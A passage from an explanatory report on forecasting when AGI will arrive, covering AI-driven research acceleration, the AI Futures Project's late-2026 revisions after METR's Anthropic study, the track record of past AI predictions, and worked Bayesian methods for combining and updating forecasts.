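| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. He had done the same with the 2025 model, and he now thinks that adjustment was right. That model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. So even the published output of a detailed model is partly an expert's opinion, and readers should judge it as they would any other expert opinion.

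### Feedback from AI research to AI progress

The gap between the automated coder and TED-AI depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. Suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and each doubling of total research effort yields *r* doublings in the efficiency of AI software. In the simplest version, the speed of progress is then proportional to

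*E*^(1 − 1/*r*)

where *E* is the efficiency reached so far. If *r* is 1.2, progress becomes 12% faster each time efficiency doubles, and the process feeds itself. If *r* is 0.8, progress becomes 16% slower each time, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. The evidence isn't precise enough to say which side of 1 the true value is on. In the December 2025 model, with Lifland's choice of numbers, improving research taste was enough to sustain the acceleration by itself in 38% of simulations.

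Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, stands between those who dismiss this feedback and those who expect an extremely fast and lasting acceleration. It expects a significant further speed-up around the time AI surpasses top human scientists, but says that guesswork significantly influences its results.

The critics' best argument is that AI companies have to run experiments to learn which ideas work, and a million AI researchers would still have to wait for the same chips. If experiments and research labour contribute equally to progress, doubling the labour alone multiplies progress by only about 1.4. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, extra AI labour makes no difference to progress.

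The AI Futures Project has accepted part of this argument. Since August, its model has required a new training run before a company benefits from better software, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays that the model leaves out. The project notes, however, that the model also omits improvements AI could make to chips and their manufacture, which would shorten the slowest takeoffs.

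Forecasters can also easily count feedback twice. If AI is already speeding up research, the recent trend includes some of that speedup, and a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds the effect of AI counts it again. The group found a version of this error in its own code and corrected it in August.

### The November update

Five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for a SAR to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected AI soonest, had given a SAR only a 50% chance before 2029.

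The group took METR's central estimates to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. If research labour and experiments contribute equally to progress, labour would have to become 1.7², or 2.9, times as productive to produce that speed-up. When the group reproduced the AI 2027 scenario with its model, progress reached a speed-up of 1.7 in about April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implies, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the update. Earlier in 2026, Second Thoughts had noted that, by the group's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 predicted for that point. Within the year, the group went from judging the speed-up to be far behind the scenario's schedule to judging it to be ahead.

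The authors used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date for SAR.

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
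| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Four of the five dates fall in 2027, but they aren't independent evidence, because nearly all the new data come from Anthropic and the methods share assumptions about how good AI must be to count as a SAR. The latest date, 2028, relies on staff estimates of their own uplift, which are probably too high, so even that date may be too early. The paper argues, however, that its exponential curve for uplift may be too cautious because it leaves out the extra speed that comes from automation.

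The earliest date deserves more suspicion. It comes from running the August model many times and keeping only the simulations that matched METR's figure. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so the simulations that were kept were unusual ones where AI improved very abruptly. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the dates later, because the growth from May to November was slower than in a typical kept simulation.

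### How far one redacted report should move a median

If a model gave a result less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's figure assumes that the measurement was right. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold. 凤凰网 reports that the authors separate the 1.9-fold rise in benchmark progress, which a public chart supports, from the 80% share due to AI and the resulting 1.7-fold contribution, which have much less public evidence. thezvi notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might hold progress back. A forecast for 2027 depends on that analysis as much as on the present speed.

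Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 70% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who began with a 4% chance that it was real should now believe it with probability

(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 23%.

Someone who distrusted the August model and began with 20% should now put the chance that the speed-up is real at 64%. If a SAR has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 when the speed-up is real and a 15% chance when it isn't, the first person's forecast is 30% and the second's is 56%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that two people can trust METR equally and still disagree about whether a SAR is more likely than not to arrive by then.

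There is a good case for starting above 4%. That figure came from a model whose developers had always adjusted its results by hand because they expected errors. AI companies had also been reporting a large speed-up for months. The researchers who produced the estimate weren't trying to confirm an earlier belief. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement Kokotajlo uses in his own estimates, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

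The forecasters don't yet know why their model failed, which is a reason to make a smaller revision. They considered changing the model's numbers and structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. If the model failed because AI helps research more than they thought, the acceleration should continue. If Anthropic benefited from a new training method and METR credited too much of the gain to AI, the August forecasts may have been about right. A forecaster who can't tell which explanation is right should move her median earlier but keep a substantial probability on the old dates. Even without a slowdown, thezvi would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

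## Checking how earlier forecasts turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. More recently, researchers have scored forecasts of narrower things, such as test results and company revenue. Readers can use the outcomes of these earlier forecasts to judge today's, as long as they don't assume the famous predictions are typical of the rest.

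### Simon, Minsky and the first predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, claimed in a lecture Simon gave in 1957 that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov. In 1960 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

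Luke Muehlhauser (2016) read many early AI predictions in their original context and concluded that people often exaggerate how much hype there was. Simon, for example, expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. That makes his forecast about employment more modest, but he was still wrong about what machines would be able to do. The most extreme quotation, in which Minsky predicts a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter made at least one clear error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

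In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date when machines could take over the most difficult scientific problems. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, most expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years. 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The shortest forecast had proved wrong by 1992, but the longest, which was also the most common, may have been right.

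### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of this history, examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the middle of any range. The predictions often differed by 50 years or more, and the most common put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The study found no sign that people tend to predict AI just in time to save their own lives, as some had supposed. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

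The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a misread spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. About a third of the 62 "expert" predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others. But the column used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Several people, including Good, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

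Armstrong then divided the predictions by the predictor's field. Of the predictions by AGI researchers, 54% put AGI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* likewise finds that people who worked in AI were at least a decade more optimistic than that last group. So predicted dates do vary with expertise, though this doesn't show whose are more accurate. Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding in 2026 despite the correction.

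Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction can fail only after its date has passed, and in 2012 a prediction of AI for 2060 could not yet have failed.

Forecasts in these data cluster at around 20 years away, but not all of them do. In AI Impacts' surveys, the wait researchers predicted fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. It would have stayed the same if they always placed AI 20 years away.

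### Scored forecasts of tests

AI Impacts' 2016 survey also asked researchers when AI would reach particular milestones. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* checked their forecasts after five and a half years and found that progress was faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. According to the table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, five years earlier than expected. It still couldn't fold laundry as well as the best people, which the researchers had expected by about 2021.

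In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, war and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions with known answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

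| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, but they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The program had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly.

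A different group forecast AI test results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
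| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

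Faulty questions may partly explain their overestimate for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that such questions had held scores to about 80%, but OpenAI's later audit suggests that they could have.

Todd's October 2026 comparison covers forecasts made for the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, which he joined in August 2025. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and most of the panel expected less. The score reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Todd's forecast of six hours was still plausible in October.

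Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He hadn't known whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old and new rates. He also hadn't realised that going from 2% to 4% on a test is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after 2025. Both mistakes are easy to correct when results arrive every few months, but forecasters of AGI don't get that kind of feedback.

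The largest error concerns mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, though mathematicians have not finished checking it. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

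Todd's comparison has an unavoidable bias. In October, a forecast for December could already have proved too slow, but not too fast. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

### Revenue and the grading of AI 2027

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Even the AI 2027 scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

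On most other measures, AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project judged that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 70–90%. If that pace holds, an event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen between July 2027 and February 2028. At 65%, it would happen in May 2028.

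That is a small error for such an unusual forecast, though the group graded its own work. A single figure for the pace also hides large differences between measures. Revenue was far ahead of the scenario, while the group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was far behind it until November. If AGI's early arrival depends on that speed-up, the predicted date could be wrong even if most of the other predictions are right.

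### Radiologists, code and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the number of US radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. Hinton's advice was clearly bad, but the headcount is weaker evidence about his technical claim, since a program could read scans better than a radiologist without taking over the rest of her job.

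Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Elon Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Ledger counts both forecasts as misses. Amodei may have been wrong mainly about timing and scope. By 2026 AI was writing most of the research code at leading AI companies, but these companies adopted it unusually early. Musk's forecast was further off, since OpenAI's agents were still failing many of the company's research tasks in October 2026.

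Driverless cars show how long it can take to get from a working product to wide use. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Tesla didn't start its service until 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each.

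Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger marks this as missed, though "might" makes it hard to score. Sarma and colleagues cite research in Denmark that found very little effect on the labour market up to early 2024. Most forecasters on the current panel had expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd says they were right.

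### Whether the errors have a pattern

The forecasts that were too low about AI's test scores are mostly medians from large groups, while those that were too high about its practical effects are mostly bold remarks by famous individuals. Because these forecasts come from different people, they don't show that the same people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effects on the world.

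The groups' forecasts of practical effects were not as optimistic. Most of the current panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also underestimated revenue. AI Digest's respondents were close on most tests, but they greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Some of those who forecast the most concern had expected AI to affect the job market more than it did.

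Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do on a computer and how much customers will pay for it. Their predictions about robots and about machines replacing whole occupations have been too early. This matters for AGI because a forecast that requires AI to do entire jobs depends on both kinds of prediction.

### Applying the record to AGI

Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proved wrong only by being too early. A forecast of 1980 has already failed because the year passed without AGI, but a forecast of 2080 can't be proved wrong yet. The many failed forecasts therefore don't show that today's are also too early, though they do show that a forecaster's confidence and distinguished career are poor reasons to believe a forecast.

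Accuracy on short-term questions may not indicate accuracy on long-term ones either. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not share a consistent view about long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two people can forecast the same test scores and still disagree about AGI because they interpret the scores differently.

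The tournament will soon provide a partial test, because one question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters also gave only a 13% chance that, by 2070, cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour or transform the economy as much. On the Institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster expected AGI by 2047 if it arrives this century. The definitions differ, but such a large shift suggests that the record on tests has already changed some people's views of AGI.

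### Correcting a forecaster for past errors

One way to correct a date is to divide how long earlier events took by how long the forecaster expected them to take. The table gives this ratio for some of the forecasts above and for Todd's rule of thumb about company heads.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024: a major open mathematics problem | 29 years | About 1.8 years, if the proof holds | 0.06 |
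| Todd, 2025: FrontierMath nearly solved | At least 4.4 years | 1.1 years | At most 0.25 |
| AI 2027, at 70–90% of its pace | 1 year | 1.1 to 1.4 years | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Company heads | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 |
| Hinton, 2016: no more need for radiologists | 5 years | More than 10 years | More than 2 |

Applied to a forecast of AGI in ten years, these ratios give anything from seven months to more than 20 years. So anyone who can choose the example can get almost any correction. The ratio has to come from the same forecaster or group, on questions as much like the new one as possible, and even then it should count only in part. If *r* is the ratio and *w* is a number from 0 to 1 for how relevant the earlier questions are, then

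corrected wait = stated wait × *r*^*w*

In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, 24 years away, if it arrives this century. If the panel made its forecast of a three-hour horizon in August 2025, it expected a wait of 16 months for something that took eight, so *r* is 0.5. If that error were fully relevant to AGI (*w* = 1), the wait for AGI would fall to 12 years and the date would move to 2038. With *w* = 0.25, the date would be 2046.

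The lower weight is more reasonable because the Institute's definition of AGI also depends on price and on a panel's agreement, and a test of software skill measures neither. The experts had also seen much of the recent progress when they answered. If they had already moved their dates to allow for it, correcting those dates again would count the same error twice.

Checking only memorable forecasts gives a biased picture of how forecasts turned out. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI that had been made by 2018, most of which nobody quotes. People remember Minsky's prediction of three to eight years, which he denied making, but not that 42% of his colleagues expected to wait more than 50. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of Armstrong and Sotala's collection, people who volunteer a prediction in public give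 dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys.

The Ledger has the same problem, since it aims to record the "loudest" predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true, but with so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The one success was the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Someone who collected only surprising successes like that one could just as easily make it look as if forecasters are always too cautious.

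It is better to choose which forecasts to check before anyone knows the results. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, publishes a set of predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition, including the ones that failed. Benaich's team chooses the questions and grades its own predictions, so an outside judge would make the grades more useful, as would stated probabilities.

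## Combining forecasts with present evidence

AGI forecasts from a survey and a trend model can differ by decades, even after correction for past errors. Someone making plans needs a single probability, which they can get by averaging the forecasts with stated weights and then adjusting the result for newer evidence.

For example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 might estimate the chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that, in the panel's judgement, can outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The numbers that come from the forecaster's judgement are illustrative, and another careful person could choose different ones.

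### A starting probability that ignores present systems

Her first number uses only the fact that researchers have tried to build AGI since 1956 and haven't succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases, which is to count one imaginary success and one imaginary failure along with the real results. After *N* failures, the next attempt then has a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of success. If each year is an attempt, the chance of success within the next *k* years is

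*k* / (*N* + *k* + 1)

After 70 years without success, that gives a probability of 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years, and 4/75, or about 5%, for the four years to the end of 2030.

Davidson (2021) shows in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that this rule is far too optimistic. In 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of what counts as an attempt. Counting each month rather than each year raises the 91% to 99%.

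Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-year chance based on comparable projects. For example, he lists 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He settles on 1/300 for AGI and considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 plausible. If the first-year chance is 1/*M*, the formula becomes

*k* / (*M* + *N* + *k* − 1)

With *M* = 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 4/373, or about 1%. Seventy years of failure have only reduced the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370, so they are weak evidence that AGI is still far away.

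One objection is that the formula counts a year in the 1950s, when a few people researched AI on very weak computers, the same as 2026. To correct for this, Davidson counts attempts by the growth of what goes into the research. He estimates that the total work done by AI researchers grows by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for research in general, so on a logarithmic scale each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The past 70 years then count as 174 and the next four as 10, which raises the chance to 10/483, or about 2%.

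One can also count each doubling of training compute as an attempt. Under Davidson's central assumptions, AGI has an even chance of arriving within the first 91 doublings, starting from the compute a dollar bought in 1956. Developers had completed about 69 doublings by the time of Grok 4. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they will complete about nine more by the end of 2030, which gives AGI a 9/(91 + 69 + 9) chance, or about 5%, of arriving during those nine. Compute has grown much faster than Davidson expected. His cautious forecast implied a largest training run of about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2036, and Grok 4 came close to that in 2025.

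Davidson gives the three ways of counting equal weight, and their average is about 3%. His own central estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) puts his figure for 2030 at about 6%, but more than half of the period it covers has now passed without AGI.

The semi-informative priors method ignores every existing AI system, so it shouldn't get much weight in a forecast for 2030. Its figures also depend heavily on what counts as a "first trial" at AGI and what probability that trial is given. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* calls the method useless because nobody can settle either sensibly, but the forecaster needs only a rough starting point.

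### Mixing the three forecasts

Her other two numbers come from the panel and from a trend model. The panel's published answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 but include no figure for 2030. Extending the panel's curve back to 2030 gives 2% to 7%, depending on the curve's shape, so she uses 5%.

For the trend model, she starts from the AI Futures Project's August medians for the automated coder, which ran from late 2027 to early 2030. The panel's AGI has to do far more than code, and a deliberate slowdown could delay it, so she gives it a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. She avoids the project's November forecasts because they already include METR's study of Anthropic, which she wants to add separately.

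The mixture is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 100%.

| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2030 | Weight (illustrative) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior that ignores present systems | 3% | 10% | 0.3 points |
| Expert panel | 5% (illustrative) | 40% | 2 points |
| Trend model | 45% (illustrative) | 50% | 22.5 points |
| **Mixture** | | | **24.8%, or about 25%** |

Nearly all of the 25% comes from the trend model. Using Laplace's 5% as the prior would add only 0.2 percentage points, while raising the trend model's weight from 50% to 60% and lowering the panel's by the same amount would add 4.

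The forecaster has no record of past AGI forecasts from which to calculate weights for the trend model and the panel. Sarma and colleagues rate growth in compute and investment as robust signals of where AI is heading, but give specific dates their lowest rating. She can still learn from narrower predictions. If the trend model gave a result three times the probability the panel gave it, and the result occurs, she should triple the ratio of the model's weight to the panel's. She should change the ratio by less if the result concerns only software, since a model can predict coding test results well and still be wrong about AI in law and teaching.

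### Updating on new evidence

To add a new piece of evidence, she asks how much more likely that evidence would be if AGI were coming by the end of 2030 than if it weren't. She multiplies the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 turns odds of 1 to 3 (a 25% chance) into 2 to 3 (40%). A ratio of 1 leaves the chance unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Take the claim that AI has caused progress at a leading company to roughly double in speed. Suppose this would be true by now in 60% of the futures in which AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and in 15% of the others. If she could be certain of the claim, the ratio would be 60/15, or 4. But what she has is a report of it, and people sometimes report things that aren't true. If *s* is the chance of such a report when the claim is true, and *f* the chance when it is false, the ratio for the report is

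(0.6*s* + 0.4*f*) / (0.15*s* + 0.85*f*)

The table applies this to three kinds of report, with illustrative values for *s* and *f*.

| Source of the claim | *s* | *f* | Likelihood ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence that settles the matter | 100% | 0% | 4 | 57% |
| Outside study with much of its evidence redacted | 80% | 20% | 1.9 | 39% |
| The company's own statement | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | 31% |

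A redacted study gets a smaller ratio because outsiders can't find its mistakes, so false findings are more likely to survive. A company's own statement gets an even smaller one, because a company that benefits from looking fast might make the same claim on weaker evidence. METR's study is redacted, so the forecaster uses 1.9, rounds it to 2, and arrives at 40%.

She can check her ratio by asking what she would have done if the study had found no such speed-up. With the numbers in the second row, she would have had to lower her estimate from 25% to 17%. If she would have kept it at 25% and blamed the redactions, she isn't entitled to raise it to 39% now.

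### How the calculation goes wrong

Counting one development several times is probably the easiest mistake to make. Wiblin's July review of the evidence included revenue, time horizons and the price of renting chips, which all rose partly because coding agents became good enough to use in late 2025. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2 and they were independent, their combined ratio of 8 would raise a probability of 25% to 73%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would raise it only to about 43%. People's opinions overlap too. Scott Alexander says in *My AI Opinions* that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, so his forecast adds little to a mixture that already includes the project's model.

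News should also change a forecast only to the extent that it is surprising. Wiblin points out that GPT-5 was right on the existing trend, although the public saw it as a flop. Anyone who had expected the trend to continue had almost no reason to change their forecast. Similarly, a forecaster who had believed Anthropic's earlier reports of a speed-up might give METR's study a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which raises a 25% forecast to 29%.

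Mixing unlike quantities can distort the result just as much. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the experts' 23% for "rapid" progress is a forecast of the panellists' answers, so it would be a mistake to use it as the panel's probability for 2030. Ignoring a forecast's conditions causes similar errors. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. If the forecaster had not allowed for one, she would have used 55% for the trend model instead of 45%, and her final answer would have been 46% instead of 40%.

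Suppose a government accepts Alexander's median of 2034 for AI that can do most knowledge-work jobs, and needs three years to prepare. If it starts in 2031, it has a 50% chance of being too late, because the median puts half the probability before 2034.

Finally, a forecast should allow for the chance that its model is wrong. If a model gives AGI a 99% chance, but there is a 20% chance that the model is badly mistaken and the true figure is 10%, the forecast should be 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 81%. Even a trend that looks very regular can be certain to break. For example, Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did in early 2026, it would equal the world's economic output in early 2028. Alexander keeps some probability on dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

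### What divides a sceptic from a believer

The same method gives very different answers when other people choose the inputs. All the inputs in this table are illustrative except the 3% prior.

| Input | Sceptic | Forecaster | Believer in short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the prior (3%) | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Weight on the panel (5%) | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| Weight on the trend model | 10% | 50% | 80% |
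| Trend model's chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Mixture | 6% | 25% | 57% |
| Likelihood ratio for METR's study | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Final chance** | **8%** | **40%** | **80%** |

If the sceptic trusted METR's study as much as the believer does, his 8% would rise to 16%. If he instead adopted only the believer's figure for the trend model, it would rise to 14%, and if he adopted only the believer's weights, to 21%. Adopting both the figure and the weights would raise it to 63%, even if he still distrusted the study.

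Both of those inputs depend mainly on whether fast progress in software and AI research will carry over to every other non-physical occupation. The sceptic can point out that the tasks agents handle reliably inside OpenAI are short, and that agents do poorly on open-ended work. The believer can reply that an AI able to do AI research would soon learn the other occupations. They would still disagree widely even if they agreed about the study, so arguing over METR's redactions won't settle the matter.

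### Thresholds written in advance

People who disagree this much tend to read each new result as support for what they already think. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the whole field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone won't settle the argument. It helps to write down beforehand how each possible result would change the forecast. METR (2025) tried something similar with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot study, in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters gave probabilities that depended on hypothetical test results. For example, they estimated how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast after AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks, if that happened by 2027.

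The next table does this for the forecaster's 40%. The thresholds and probabilities are illustrative.

| Result by the end of 2027 | Chance of this if AGI comes by the end of 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | 40% becomes, if it happens | 40% becomes, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In most of 20 occupations outside software, blind judges prefer an agent's work to an experienced professional's | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
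| Over three months in an office job, an agent improves at least half as much as a new hire | 60% | 20% | 67% | 25% |
| OpenAI's agents complete 80% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks | 80% | 40% | 57% | 18% |
| Training compute for the largest models grows less than threefold a year | 20% | 40% | 25% | 47% |

The first result would be the most useful, because it concerns the occupations that the sceptic and the believer disagree about. The third would be more informative if it didn't happen, because that would suggest a known trend had broken. If the trend continues, with the agents' odds of success rising as they did between March and October 2026, they will pass 80% in about August 2027. The forecaster shouldn't apply all four updates in full, because the results would share some causes.

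A good threshold can become useless once models reach it. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. But if the reported 50% horizon of about a working week is right, and success falls off with task length as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, the best models' 80% horizon is already about eight hours. Confirming this would show that the panel had underestimated the pace of progress, but it should hardly change a forecast made at the end of 2026.

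### From a probability to a decision

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for the scenarios that forecasts describe rather than plan around their dates. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Language models drafted most of the report that gives this advice, and RAND's researchers then checked it, but the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

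The probability still matters, because preparing too early and too late have different costs. Suppose preparing costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. It is worth doing when the probability of AGI by then is greater than *C*/*L*. If a team that tests new AI systems costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20, it is worth paying for at any probability above 5%, so the sceptic, the forecaster and the believer should all support it. If strict licensing of AI models costs 12 units to prevent the same loss, the threshold is 60%, and only the believer should support it. The three can therefore agree on many decisions even if they disagree about the date.

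Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss is large enough. They add that the harms of acting too early are easy to overlook. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones, hamper open-source developers and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions they prevent. Sarma and colleagues prefer measures that would be useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems. But they admit that many of these measures won't be ready in time if AGI is only a few years away.

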